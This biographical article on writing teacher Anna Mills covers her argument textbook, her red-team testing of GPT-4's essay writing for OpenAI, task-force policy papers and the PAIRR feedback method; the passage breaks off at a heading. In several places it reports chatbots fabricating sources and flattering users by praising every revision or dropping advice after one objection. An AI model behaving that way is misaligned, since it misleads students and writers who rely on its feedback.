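# Anna Mills: writing teacher, open-textbook author and public voice on AI in education

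## Writing teacher and open-textbook author, 2005 to 2022

Anna Mills teaches writing at community colleges in the San Francisco Bay Area and wrote the free textbook *How Arguments Work*. Since 2022 she has also written and spoken widely about what large language models mean for education. These programs, also called AI text generators, are trained on large amounts of text and write new text on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Mills assigns essays because she believes writing them teaches students to think, but a student can hand in a passable essay that a program wrote in seconds, without doing that thinking.

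A community college is a public two-year college that charges low fees and admits almost any adult who applies, so one classroom may hold an eighteen-year-old who plans to transfer to a university, a care worker studying for a nursing qualification and a parent who last wrote an essay fifteen years ago. Almost every college student in the United States has to take one or two semesters of writing, usually in the first year, according to OSU-OKC's *first year english composition 2026* (2026), the course book of a college in Oklahoma City. In a first-year composition course, students read other people's arguments, summarise and judge them, and then write their own essays using sources.

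Mills teaches writing as a process, breaking an essay into stages and helping students at each one while they can still change course. According to her CV, whose latest entries date from 2024, her students at City College of San Francisco began with active reading and sample essays, then brainstormed, outlined and drafted, and gave one another feedback. She met them in conferences to help them find topics that interested them and to guide their revisions. For grammar, she used a modified error log, with exercises that targeted the most important mistakes in each student's writing. Reading the drafts makes this approach very time-consuming for instructors.

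### From tutoring to teaching

Mills studied English at Williams College in Massachusetts, where she tutored other students in writing for three years, helped run the Writing Lab for one, and graduated in 1998. Her jobs outside colleges included a technical writing internship at the computer company Sun Microsystems and two years as a writer and web developer for the nonprofit CompuMentor. She also tutored English at all levels for four years before teaching her own classes, according to City College of San Francisco's *Anna Mills Biography* (2007). In July 2005 she completed a master's degree in writing and literature at Bennington College in Vermont, with an emphasis on nonfiction. (The 2007 biography lists it as a Master of Fine Arts, the CV as a Master of Arts.) Her essays appeared in magazines such as *The Sun* and *Salmagundi*, and she reviewed nature writing on a blog.

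She did nearly all of her teaching before ChatGPT at City College, where she taught from August 2005 to June 2022. Her courses included first-year composition, writing about literature, an introduction to poetry, and developmental classes for students not yet ready for college-level English. From 2008 she specialised in Argumentative Writing and Critical Thinking, and she developed the textbook while teaching it. She usually built a course around one theme, such as climate change, food or gender.

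Mills used software in her teaching long before AI text generators became part of her work. From 2009 she designed every course as a hybrid, supplementing class meetings with a learning management system, a website that holds a course's readings, assignments, quizzes and grades. The system she used most recently at City College was Canvas. She taught entirely online for four semesters during the pandemic. She also trained colleagues to use Hypothesis and Perusall, which let a class comment together in the margins of a text. Her list of classroom tools includes Turnitin, which compares student papers with existing texts to detect copying.

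In August 2022 Mills moved to College of Marin, north of San Francisco, and in August 2023 she added classes at Cañada College, south of the city. Published biographies differ on her current posts, mostly because they date from different years. Innovative Educators' *Anna Mills* lists her at Marin after 17 years at City College, and AAC&U's *Anna Mills* also lists only Marin. Electronic Book Review's *Anna Mills*, the fullest recent biography, lists both Marin and Cañada, as does the CV. That biography is undated, so it does not show whether she still holds both posts in December 2026.

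### How the textbook teaches argument

Mills opens the book by arguing that writing is central to universities and professions because "it is our best tool for sharpening our thinking." She borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the snap judgements people make all day and the slow, effortful reasoning they need for a hard question. Writing an essay forces people to reason slowly, whereas social media and headlines reward snap judgements. Mills admits to students that slow reasoning stays hard, and that while drafting the introduction she had to keep reminding herself that ideas always start out foggy.

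The method owes a lot to *They Say / I Say*, a popular textbook by Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein, which holds that skilled writers rely on a stock of basic moves and that students can learn these from fill-in-the-blank phrases. Graff and Birkenstein doubt that students gain much from studying syllogisms and fallacies, but Mills thinks the principles are worth teaching if teachers drop the terminology. Students using her book learn to question the assumption that an earlier event caused a later one, but they need not memorise the Latin name for this mistake.

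The chapters follow the order in which a student would work. Chapter 2 shows how to find the structure of someone else's argument, chapter 3 how to summarise it, chapter 4 how to test its strength, and chapter 5 how to answer it. Research papers come next, then appeals to emotion and trust. Later chapters cover drafting, organisation, grammar and style.

Mills demonstrates the first two steps on a short argument of her own, "Wouldn't We All Cross the Border?" Students begin by writing notes beside each paragraph and labelling each claim as one of fact (what is so), value (what is good or bad) or policy (what people should do). The title implies a claim of fact, that anyone desperate enough would cross a border illegally. The last paragraph contains several claims of policy, and its final sentence is a call for empathy, respect and help for migrants. Mills chooses a narrower claim as the main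 point, "Border policy should not criminalize undocumented immigrants," because the rest of the piece has little about how to help migrants. She warns that writers often go a little beyond their main point at the end.

Next the student draws a map, with arrows running from reasons to claims. Words such as "if", "then" and "therefore" show where the arrows go. In this example, the first reason is that most people in desperate circumstances would cross the border without feeling they had done wrong. An arrow runs from it to the claim that crossing is ethical and reasonable, another from there to the claim that walls and detention centres are unjust, and a last one to the conclusion that the country needs a different policy. The words "I admit" introduce a counterargument, that fully open borders would endanger security, and "but surely" introduces the reply, that a country can regulate its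 border without treating needy people as criminals. The student adds both to the map, then notes a limit, which is that the argument covers desperate migrants and has little bearing on people who would simply prefer to live in the United States.

The student then writes the summary from the map, and the template phrases are most useful at this stage. The book lists them for every part of an argument. "It is true that ___, but ___" concedes a point and then answers it, while "She reasons that ___" introduces a reason. Mills spends some time on the choice of a single verb. Writing that the author "says" something tells a reader almost nothing. "Urges" fits the border argument because that argument refers to justice and to what people "must" do. "Demands" might make the author sound pushy, and "asks us to consider" would suit a more tentative piece. To choose a verb, the student has to reread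 the text, probably many times.

LibreTexts' *Yes and Suggest a way to add to the argument* reproduces a shorter example of assessing and answering an argument. Someone argues that anyone born in the United States has a right to citizenship because citizenship there depends on birth. The reason only repeats the claim and so doesn't support it, which logicians call circular reasoning. Mills wants students to add to the argument as well as criticize it. A weak reason does not make a claim false, so the student can keep the claim and supply a better reason, that the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution guarantees citizenship by birth. The book calls this move "Yes, and…". The other openings it teaches are "Maybe. We need to know…", which asks for more information, "Yes, if…", which limits the claim, and "Instead, I would argue…", which replaces it.

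The obvious risk of templates is that students may fill in the blanks without thinking. Mills's defence, in effect, is that choosing the right phrase takes judgement. That is persuasive if the student actually makes the choice. But a finished summary looks the same whether or not its writer weighed "urges" against "demands", and large language models are very good at producing such summaries.

### Making the book, and who uses it

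*How Arguments Work* is an open educational resource (OER), meaning teaching material that is free to use and licensed for others to copy and usually to adapt. Mills's licence lets others copy and change most of the text if they credit the source and do not use it commercially. She says she made the book open because, as a tutor, she had often wanted a writing guide she could send a student to on the spot without the student having to buy it, and because she liked the idea of teachers reshaping one another's work.

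The money came from three successive grants that Mills won from the Open Educational Resources Initiative of the Academic Senate for California Community Colleges, which represents the colleges' faculty on academic matters. The state legislature funded the initiative in 2018 to lower the cost of course materials. *The How Arguments Work Student Contribution Contest* describes the second and third grants as paying for additions to the book. An Ontario library catalogue lists the book under Mills, Chow and colleagues (2020) and gives its date of issue as June 2020.

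Mills was lead writer on seven original chapters and on four that she adapted, with permission, from other open textbooks. She also managed 14 English instructors from California community colleges, who wrote, adapted and reviewed sections, quizzes, sample essays and grading guides over two years. The book lists 12 contributing instructors by name. Mills revised the text in response to six anonymous peer reviews arranged by the initiative. It is available on LibreTexts, a free online library of open textbooks, and instructors can load the quizzes and assignments directly into Canvas.

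Figures for the book's use come from Mills and from the book's own contest site. *An Open Pedagogy Project*, on that site, gives an earlier count of 45 colleges, more than 250,000 page views and about 170 instructors who had downloaded the Canvas materials. Mills reports 380,881 page views and 278 Canvas downloads by September 2023. Her CV also gives an undated count of 63 or more colleges. Many are California community colleges, but the list also includes Kent State University in Ohio, the University of Maryland and Southern Leyte State University in the Philippines. These numbers are large for a composition textbook written on state grants, but they are loose measures of use, because a college is counted even if only one instructor assigns one chapter, and a page view may last only a couple of seconds.

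Reviewers have mostly liked the book. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called it practical and well written on downes.ca and expected it to make "a huge difference to students", though he had "quibbles here and there" that he didn't specify. A reviewer for MERLOT, a catalogue of online teaching materials, praised the clear progression of skills and the extended examples, but found the book heavy on text and weighted towards the humanities, with few applications in science and engineering. The exercises gave students no feedback on their answers, and the audio and some links failed in the downloaded version.

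Raymond (2026) adapted the book for a course and reviewed it in *OER Honorarium Review*, which Bentley University published in May 2026. Raymond valued the sentence frames and the close attention to language and audience, but simplified the vocabulary, added nuance to the discussion of sources, and cut or changed sections that did not suit the course. Some of these changes amount to criticism, since a book for first-year students should not need easier words. The licence exists to permit such changes, though, and Raymond thought the result worth the considerable time it took. None of these reviews measures whether students who use the book write better.

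The section with the citizenship example is 5.4 in Mills's book, but it also appears on LibreTexts as section 11.4 of one course book and section 14.4 of another copy. Both copies still refer readers back to "Section 4.4", the number in the original. LibreTexts also has a French version, whose fifth chapter is *Répondre à un argument*.

### English lead for the state initiative

In 2021 Mills became the initiative's English discipline lead, helping English instructors across the state's community colleges find and use open materials. She compiled a long list of free textbooks and matched it to the colleges' standard course outlines so that instructors could see which books suited their courses. She led five webinars, answered individual enquiries and drew up customised lists for City College and for Golden West College in southern California. An email list she started in November 2021 had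 108 members by the following September. Most of this work involved reading and sorting other people's materials, then sharing them with notes on what they were good for.

She treated her own book as unfinished in the same way. Its introduction invites students and instructors to comment in the margins through Hypothesis. In July 2022 she received a research fellowship, with money from the Hewlett Foundation, to survey students through a contest that offered recognition or cash prizes for ideas for improving the text. The current online edition of *How Arguments Work* has a sixteenth chapter, on artificial intelligence and college writing. Mills later wrote a separate textbook on that subject.

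These habits suited a subject that had no finished textbook. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, Mills began publishing a list of readings on AI text generators and teaching. She included questions she had not answered and a form for others to submit samples of machine-written essays.

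## Responding to AI text generators, 2022 to 2024

Mills started sharing articles about AI and education on social media in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. She used GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI had offered since 2020, to produce sample essays to show other teachers what such software wrote, and she joined discussions on OpenAI's forum for developers. By 15 August she had drafted a rule for students, which Mills (2023) quoted in *What to Do About AI Text Generators*, a talk for educators. Students could use a text generator only if the assignment called for it or allowed it, and they had to disclose which text came from the AI.

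### The resource list

The Writing Across the Curriculum Clearinghouse, an open-access website that depends largely on volunteers, hosts the resource list that Mills began in September 2022. The movement it is named after encourages teachers of every subject to assign writing, on the grounds that students learn by writing. Besides readings and questions, *AI Text Generators and Teaching Writing* (Mills, 2022) offered strategies for limiting the harm that text generators might do to the teaching of writing. Mills also asked visitors to comment in the margins of the articles and to suggest additions.

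The readings fill an online document with more than twenty headings. Some cover how the software works, how to prompt it and what policies colleges have adopted. Others collect assignments that use text generators, slides that teachers can adapt, students' views and materials in Spanish. Matthew Cheney's "There Is No Ethical Use of AI" shares a section with a *Wired* article on five ways ChatGPT can improve your writing. Mills keeps a separate heading for prominent pieces that may contain hype or errors, and warns that she does not endorse everything she lists. She introduces the document in *AI Text Generators*, where she calls herself a writing teacher "who is not an expert in the field" and hopes that a larger group from the profession will replace her list with its own. She counted more than 11,000 visits to the resource page by summer 2024.

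### Testing GPT-4 for OpenAI

OpenAI noticed her posts. In August 2022 the company asked her to help test GPT-4, then unreleased, as Mills (2023) recounts in *ChatGPT Just Got Better. What Does That Mean for Our Writing Assignments*, an essay for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. She agreed, under a nondisclosure agreement, to take part in red teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws by thinking like attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes recruiting more than 50 outside experts in fields ranging from nuclear risk to education, and names Mills among them in the acknowledgements.

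Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, lists 14 testers whom the *Financial Times* interviewed. Mills, who was "testing for learning loss", is the only community college teacher among them. The testers each worked 10 to 40 hours, and OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour. Murgia does not say whether Mills was among those paid. Mills describes herself as a consultant but mentions no fee.

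Mills's task was to find out how well GPT-4 could write college essays, so she gave it typical assignments and varied the wording of her requests. She once asked both GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to summarise a magazine article by a mother whose son wore dresses to school. Both summaries were accurate. GPT-3.5's was flatter and mentioned only the boy's wish to wear dresses and other people's reactions, while GPT-4's included his confidence and made clear that the mother was describing her own experience. Mills felt "amazement and dread", but both wore off after a week or so. She kept finding the essays "underdeveloped" or "lacking specifics", and the model still made up facts and sources.

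OpenAI's exam results show a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. But both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and 2 out of 5 on each of the two Advanced Placement English exams, which high school students take for college credit. These scores are too coarse to reflect better sentences, but they support Mills's judgement that GPT-4 "was better, but it was also the same."

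Mills also tested whether GPT-4's writing could pass for a particular student's. With the student's permission, she gave the model a short sample of their writing that contained errors and asked it to continue in the same style. The grammar in its continuation was flawless, and when she told it to add mistakes, it put several glaring ones in the first paragraph and none after that. The student had made only small slips, such as a missing apostrophe. An attentive teacher would probably have noticed the difference, though Mills expected later models to imitate individual writers much better.

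She then wrote a detailed report for OpenAI on academic integrity and learning loss, meaning the learning students miss when a program does their writing. The report called for technical measures to make AI text identifiable, such as watermarking. Mills's CV is the only source for the report's contents. The 12 risks listed in OpenAI's own report do not include learning loss; the closest is "overreliance".

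A text generator builds a passage by predicting likely next words. A watermark shifts those choices towards a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but software can find. This could give better evidence than ordinary AI detection, which relies on guesses based on the style of the text. However, a watermark is only there if the company that runs the model adds one, and a student might still remove it with a paraphrasing program.

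Mills (2023) turned the idea into proposals for government in *Towards Transparency*, a talk she gave that May. She suggested that regulators could require AI companies to keep a record of everything their models write, so that anyone could check a passage against it. Governments could also offer prizes for better ways of identifying AI text and ban software sold to disguise it. Her concern extended beyond the classroom to readers of product reviews and political posts, who also have an interest in knowing whether a person wrote what they are reading. Sarah Elaine Eaton, a scholar of academic integrity, had called it "pointless and futile" to look for the line between human and machine writing once most writing mixes the two. Mills replied by comparing detection to cybersecurity, which is never fully reliable but still useful. The comparison works well for spam, where a mistake does little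 harm, but is weaker for a student facing an accusation of cheating. Mills opposed using detection to punish students.

### From AI-resistant assignments to motivation

When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, Mills had nearly finished testing the successor to its underlying model, but she was not free to discuss her tests. On 17 January 2023, *Critical AI* published "Adapting College Writing for the Age of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT", an essay on next steps for educators that Mills wrote with Lauren Goodlad, a literature scholar at Rutgers University. Two days later, *Inside Higher Ed* published Mills's essay "Seeing Past the Dazzle of ChatGPT", in which she called on academics to develop guidelines together.

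At the time, Mills was recommending assignments about images and video. ChatGPT accepted only text, so a student would have to describe the picture or transcribe the video before the program could help. She repeated the advice in her talk on 27 January, under the heading "Assign writing tasks text generators aren't good at". She also suggested assigning some writing in class, holding conferences with students, and collecting outlines and drafts. She opposed a return to handwriting, which is hard for many disabled students, and saw no point in blocking ChatGPT on college networks when students had phones.

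In the talk, Mills also endorsed critical AI literacy, which means understanding how AI systems work, how they fail and whom they may harm well enough to decide whether and how to use them. On a slide, she called training students to use text generators as a job skill "not necessary, not a priority," because the programs were easy to use and would soon change.

Mills's *Chronicle* essay appeared nine days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. She called it "a dead end" to design assignments around what AI does badly, and said she had been among those recommending images and video. GPT-4 could analyse images, although the public could not yet use that feature. A student could paste in an article, recent news or quotations and ask for an essay based on them. Personal writing offered little protection either, because GPT-4 could produce a passable, if clichéd, story about learning to read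 and a "pretty decent pseudo-reflection" on a writing process that had never taken place. Mills later put the question "Can we out-prompt it?" on the agenda for a talk.

GPT-4 does not fully explain why she changed her advice. According to the dates on her CV, she finished testing the model in December, so she already knew in January how well it wrote and how it handled sources. In her slides that month, she mentioned GPT-4 only as a rumour and warned that capabilities were changing fast. She may have first learned of the image feature in March, but she probably knew much of the rest before her readers did.

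In the *Chronicle* essay, Mills also disagreed with John Warner, a writing teacher and author who had asked in December 2022 why students should keep doing work that AI can do. Warner wanted teachers to fail fluent but dull prose and to ask students for synthesis and a perspective of their own. Mills found this inspiring but answered that GPT-4 could already pass such assignments, since it would invent a "unique perspective" on request. She also rejected his premise, arguing that teachers don't assign essays because the world needs more of them, so a machine's ability to write one has no bearing on whether a student should.

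Instead, she recommended the step-by-step teaching she already practised, and advised teachers to choose topics that matter to students and explain what writing does for the writer. She asked colleges to support this extra work with teaching assistants and smaller classes. Her point about the value of writing will hold however good the models become, unlike the advice about images. But she offered no evidence of how many students would stop using text generators if they cared more about the assignment, and a teacher who follows all of her advice still cannot be sure who wrote a paper.

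She also wanted classes to study AI and to practise spotting nonsense written in a scholarly style. For example, she prompted GPT-4 to explain to academics why people who eat worms choose better life partners. The output described worm eaters as open-minded, adaptable and nonconformist.

In June 2023 Mills published an article with Maha Bali of the American University in Cairo and Lance Eaton in the *Journal of Applied Learning and Teaching*. They argued that open educational practices, which include sharing teaching materials freely and developing them in public, offer a framework for responding to AI as an ongoing process. As she had with her textbook, Mills licensed her slides for reuse and left many open for comments. But this approach relies heavily on unpaid work. At the end of the January talk she said she was contingent faculty (a teacher without a permanent post), called the project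 "a labor of love" and gave links for donations.

### The MLA-CCCC joint task force

The larger group that Mills had hoped for formed in January 2023. The Modern Language Association (MLA) represents scholars of language and literature in the United States, and the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC) represents college writing teachers. Their leaders convened a joint task force to develop resources, guidelines and professional standards on AI and writing, according to CCCC. The April 2024 membership list has ten names: co-chairs Holly Hassel and Elizabeth Mathews Losh, Kofi Adisa, Antonio Byrd, Leonardo Flores, David Green, Sarah Z. Johnson, Matthew Kirschenbaum, A. Lockett and Mills. Adisa, Johnson and Mills taught at two-year colleges.

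According to her CV, Mills helped draft all three of the group's working papers and wrote a *Quick Start Guide to AI and Writing* with Hassel. She also led the subcommittee that created *Exploring AI Pedagogy*, an online collection in which teachers describe what they have tried in class. Anyone can contribute, and the entries are informal reflections that are useful for ideas but don't show whether a method works.

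In the first paper, from 2023, the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI set out the risks and benefits of AI for writing, literature and language programmes. It recommended policies that draw on teachers' existing strengths, and left subjects such as citation and linguistic diversity for later papers. A July 2023 webinar presenting the paper drew 1,700 people, by Mills's count.

In the second paper, *Generative AI and Policy Development* (2024), the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI recommended that colleges set broad definitions and principles, departments offer advice suited to their subjects, and teachers write the detailed, enforceable rules for each class. The task force said that these policies must not contradict one another and should start from what students are supposed to learn. A teacher who assigns free-writing so that students practise finding ideas should rule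 out AI for that task, but might allow it later as one way to organise a draft. The task force also urged colleges to avoid blanket bans and harsh penalties, and to use AI detection cautiously "or not at all". It considered complete hostility to AI a mistake, because the tools would then spread through intellectual life without help from the humanities.

The third paper, *Building a Culture for Generative AI Literacy* (Adisa, Byrd and colleagues, 2024), involved other professional organisations and had 20 authors, including Mills. It lists 12 things students should learn to do, including checking AI output for accuracy, relevance and bias, writing effective prompts, disclosing their use of AI, and recognising when it is holding back their learning or their growth as writers. The paper also advises against using language models to grade students or write them tailored feedback. This advice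 is in some tension with Mills's role as an adviser to MyEssayFeedback, an app that gives students AI comments on their writing.

### Does the third paper promote AI in every course?

*MLA on AI* (2024), a post on the blog Not of General Interest, asked whether the third paper strongly promotes the use of generative AI in every course and answered, "You betcha." The blogger argued that instructors would have to check AI output as well as student papers for the same salary, and that those on insecure contracts might lose their jobs if they opted out. The blogger also objected to a passage about addressing instructors' "resistance, fear, and hesitation", reading it as an attempt to overcome doubts without listening to them.

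Adisa and colleagues want AI literacy throughout a course, but that includes deciding against AI, so their paper does not quite support the main charge. They ask students to work out which uses of AI, "if any", suit a writing task and to explain their choice. They suggest that teachers discuss the freedom not to use AI, and describe critical AI literacy as "neither for nor against" it. A teacher could cover most of the 12 outcomes with printed samples of AI text.

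The blogger's point about pressure is better supported. Learning to write effective prompts is hard without using the software, and Adisa and colleagues say that first-year writing courses have a special responsibility to teach students to use AI "critically and effectively". They call ignoring AI unsustainable for teachers. They ask colleagues to respect the choice to opt out, but warn that opting out shifts work to other instructors and could count against a teacher in hiring and evaluation. They are much more insistent than Mills was in her January 2023 slide.

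To address workload, the second paper recommended stipends for training and the third proposed shared course materials to cut preparation time, but the task force could not require colleges to provide either. The task force worked until early 2025, and MLA describes it as the predecessor of its own Task Force on AI in Research and Teaching.

### Speaking and advisory roles

Mills's CV lists more than 50 talks, workshops and panels on AI between January 2023 and July 2024. Most were for American colleges, but she also spoke to audiences in Ireland, Singapore, Indonesia and Egypt.

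She joined the teaching staff of the American Association of Colleges and Universities' (AAC&U) 2024–25 institute on AI and the curriculum to advise teams of faculty from participating colleges. AAC&U lists her among the institute's faculty, but her CV is the only source for her other three advisory roles. In October 2023 she joined a small advisory group for the AI Pedagogy Project at Harvard's metaLAB, commented on a trial version of the project's website of teaching resources and contributed to the finished site.

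In March 2024 she gave feedback on *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of the United Nations advisory body on AI, as part of a consultation on education. The body published its final report that September. In August 2024 she joined an MLA team advising the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Her CV, which ends in 2024, lists no published work by the team.

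## Teaching students to question AI feedback, 2022 to 2026

By autumn 2023 Mills had decided that her students could use AI to comment on their drafts but not to help write them. That November she told Leon Furze, in the interview *AI Q&A*, that when AI supplies the ideas, the outline or the revision, students lose their sense of which thoughts and decisions are their own. She wanted inexperienced writers to develop that sense first. Comments leave the writing to the student, who has to decide whether each one is right. She had long recommended the grammar checker Grammarly while showing students some of its bad suggestions.

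Mills treats practice in doubting fluent text as central to critical AI literacy, but the term covers more. In *Bad Ideas About AI and Writing* (2026), a collection of short essays for general readers, Basgier, Mills and colleagues include a definition from the MLA-CCCC task force, which drew on Maha Bali. It lists skepticism, questioning, "situatedness, and an awareness of power." In practice, a student should ask whether a passage is true, whose view of the world it reflects and who gains when people use the system that wrote it. Mills told Furze that she covered bias and fabrication in class but had not worked out how to bring in labour, copyright or environmental damage.

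She gave students a shorter version in *'Never trust it'*, an undated interview in The Guardsman, City College's student newspaper, which describes her as a writing instructor there. Unless a teacher has given other directions, she said, students should never trust AI but should turn to it as they might to a tutor. The two parts of this advice are in tension, because people usually go to a tutor about things they can't judge for themselves. Mills spends much of her second textbook trying to reconcile them.

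### A textbook on AI for students

Mills (2025) addresses students directly in *AI and College Writing*, which she has called a letter to them. A state programme for courses with no textbook costs funded the work from summer 2024 to summer 2025. As with her first textbook, she posted the draft online and asked teachers and students to comment. One heading in the draft was an order, "Don't let AI brainstorm, write, revise, or edit (in college)". In the published version, it became "Reasons not to let AI" do these things.

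The book warns that AI makes things up, fails to credit its sources, may expose private information and repeats human prejudice. The chapter on sources, which Mills wrote with Bali, contains her most careful test. In July 2024 she asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ten times each, about "Intentionally Equitable Hospitality", an idea about education that Bali developed with colleagues in a group called Virtually Connecting. None of the 30 answers named Bali or the group, and all ten from Claude were about the hospitality industry. When Mills asked whose concept it was, ChatGPT and Claude each named a real person who had nothing to do with it, while Gemini's answers correctly named Bali or her colleagues. A student who cited any of the first 30 answers by the usual rules would have credited a chatbot with Bali's idea or a garbled version of it.

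Some of the book is out of date. Mills tells students that AI copies patterns without thinking, and that when its text matches reality, "that's partly luck." As in her worm-eating exercise, she offers nonsense that ChatGPT wrote on request, this time a solemn sentence about the ecological relationship between snails and cheese. But a person told to write mock scholarship might produce something similar. Luck is also no longer a reasonable explanation for what these systems get right, since they have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer can check step by step. The citation tests describe models from 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones she recommended in 2025. Mills has also updated her account. In July 2026 she said on the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast, in *Feedback, Voice, and AI in the Writing Classroom with Anna Mills* (2026), that AI can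 now browse and use tools, so people can make it go back and check whether it has changed their words. Models still make confident mistakes, so her advice to check their output has held up better than her explanation of why they fail.

The chapter on harms fills the gap she had described to Furze. It covers energy and water use, training on copyrighted work, low-paid and sometimes traumatic labour, invasion of privacy, and the possibility that advanced AI could act against human interests. Her figure for water, a 16-ounce bottle for every 10 to 50 responses, is an estimate for GPT-3, which was already an old model when she wrote. Mills doesn't try to settle how serious each harm is. She tells students that she uses AI herself, and compares it to internet search, which also has problems with bias, misinformation and energy use but which few people want to get rid of. She thinks it makes more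 sense to shape a technology with this much momentum than to try to stop it, and hopes her classes will produce citizens who demand better.

Mills admits that this position "feels a little too convenient", since she enjoys chatbots and has a motive to excuse them. Its weak point is how a class would affect the companies, because a student who learns to criticise AI while using it adds to demand for it immediately, while any influence on regulation is distant and uncertain. Her doubts lead her to firmly conclude that she should not force students to use AI. She advises students whose teachers assign it to ask for an AI-free option with the same learning goals.

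### The tutor test

Mills advises students who use AI to consider what each use does to their own thinking. This is hard because people misjudge their own learning. She cites a study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in which students who heard a polished lecture believed they had learned more than students who worked through problems, but did worse on the test. A chatbot that makes an assignment feel easy may also lead students to overestimate how much they have learned.

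The rule of thumb for students asking a chatbot for help is to consider whether an ethical tutor would agree to the request. A tutor will explain covalent bonding again in different words, invent practice questions or point out where an argument is hard to follow, but will not write the student's paragraph. Students can also act as the tutor and correct the chatbot's explanation of a concept. Mills likens the chatbot to a cousin who knows a lot but gets mixed up. Since a learner may not notice a wrong explanation, she suggests comparing it with course materials, asking the chatbot how an expert would criticise its answer, and talking to a person.

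Mills supports her case against letting AI revise with an example. Jennifer Vo-Nguyen, a student at Portland State University, opened an essay on cheap clothes by writing that one in ten Vietnamese children aged 5 to 17 "are slave workers". Mills asked ChatGPT for a rewrite, and it changed the phrase to "are involved in child labor". The result was slightly smoother but lost the essay's central accusation. Mills also ran Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech through Grammarly, which flagged 16 errors and suggested replacing "been seared" with "suffered". A student who expects the software to know better might accept both changes, which a confident writer would reject.

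Mills acknowledges that writing teachers she respects allow AI for brainstorming and drafting, and that some learning can happen that way. She lets disability specialists decide when a student needs more AI help than her rule permits.

### How PAIRR works

Peer and AI Review + Reflection (PAIRR) turns these ideas into a sequence of classroom steps. It began at the University of California, Davis, while Mills was doing similar work with MyEssayFeedback, and the two efforts later joined. The California Education Learning Lab, a state funder, now supports PAIRR at eight public colleges and universities, and Mills is co-principal investigator.

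Suppose a student has drafted an essay urging the city to put solar panels on its schools. The draft opens in an overheated classroom, then spends two pages describing every kind of solar energy. The essay is invented, but the replies to the chatbot below come from Mills's book. The class first reads about how AI works and the ethical objections to it, and students may opt out of the AI steps.

Classmates then review the draft. Lisa Sperber of the Davis team recommends groups of three or four, a rubric written for the assignment, and feedback on argument and evidence before feedback on sentences. One classmate likes the opening, and another has trouble following the two pages on technology.

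Next the student pastes the PAIRR prompt and the draft into a chatbot, and can add the assignment and rubric. The prompt calls for two strengths and two possible areas for revision, with quotations from the draft. It steers the chatbot towards describing how readers might respond rather than predicting a grade. The chatbot might write that readers will connect with the classroom scene but may wonder what solar thermal plants have to do with schools, and suggest cutting that material and making the thesis more specific. Mills thinks even a wrong comment in this form is useful, because it reminds the student that writing has human readers.

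The student must then answer at least twice. The first reply might be a blunt "I'm not convinced I really need to make the thesis more specific." In the second, the student could admit that readers may get lost in the descriptions of solar energy, but say they don't want to cut them and ask for help working out why. Mills's other suggestions include asking for clarification, requesting the opposite view and asking how the essay might relate to popcorn.

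The second reply is probably more useful. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so if one drops its advice about the thesis after a single objection, that doesn't show the thesis was fine. Mills learned this when she asked Claude for comments on a workshop description. It praised each revision, and she ended up listing every point and activity she had planned. The organiser gently suggested cutting the detail, and Mills agreed after a few hours of indignation.

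After the exchange, the student writes a reflection on both sets of comments. Mills provides template phrases, as she did in *How Arguments Work*, such as "If I follow the AI suggestion to ___, I'm concerned that ___". While writing the reflection, the student might realise that the long description was meant to show that rooftop panels suit schools better than the alternatives. They then revise the draft themselves, keeping the comparison but cutting it to a paragraph.

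Mills described a newer exercise in July 2026, when the team was still piloting it. The chatbot gives two sets of advice that are each reasonable but cannot both be followed. For the solar essay, one set might recommend dropping the other technologies to keep the focus on schools, and the other might recommend expanding them to show that the city has weighed its options. The student has to decide what the essay is for. This seems a better test of judgement than asking for objections, since a student who finds all the advice convincing still has to choose.

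The team publishes its prompts, readings and reflection questions as open educational resources, and Mills said the University of Georgia had adapted them for its own programme.

### MyEssayFeedback

Mills has been a volunteer adviser to MyEssayFeedback, a not-for-profit app, since spring 2023. A former professor of mathematics and music developed it, and writing instructors helped shape it. Students get AI comments on a draft, reply to them and reflect. The teacher can see the whole exchange and add to it, and the app automatically records participation credit in the learning management system. Teachers can also share feedback prompts through the app's library.

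Mills recommends the app because it reduces the work of supervising these exchanges. By 2025 she had spent four semesters inviting students to reflect on AI feedback, and she reports that they overwhelmingly found it useful. Their responses are encouraging but weak evidence, because they were answering the teacher who set the task. She still assigns peer review and visits to human tutors.

### What the Davis study measured

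The main published evidence on PAIRR comes from the Davis team's 2025 study in *Computers and Composition*, which Sperber summarises in her chapter of *Bad Ideas*. The team studied 654 students in composition and large science classes who received both peer review and comments from ChatGPT 3.5. Most students (58%) preferred the combination, while 36% preferred peer feedback alone and 7% preferred AI feedback alone. Three-quarters noticed similarities between the two sets of comments, and Sperber thinks this agreement made students trust both more. Students valued the AI comments for being organised, tied to the rubric and easy to act on, but often found them too general. Classmates knew the course, offered support and gave deeper comments, but sometimes praised a draft without criticising it.

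In the second half of the study, the team also recorded whether students continued the conversation with the chatbot. Of 292 students, 36% (about 105) did. Among these, 71% preferred combined feedback and 19% preferred peer feedback alone. Sperber takes this as a sign that interaction makes AI feedback more useful, but students may equally have continued because they already liked the AI comments. PAIRR's requirement of two replies is based on a reasonable teaching idea, but these figures can't show that it works.

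On the podcast, Mills said students wanted both kinds of feedback, not one or the other, then added that they "mostly" preferred both. That qualification is needed because more than a third wanted only their classmates' comments.

None of these figures measures students' writing. Sperber says it "remains to be seen" how far AI tools will support students' development as writers. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar classes with and without the AI step, looking at revised drafts and preferably also at later essays written without AI. ChatGPT 3.5 is also far weaker than the models students use in 2026. Better models may give more specific comments, but students may find their advice harder to question.

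### Can a program give feedback?

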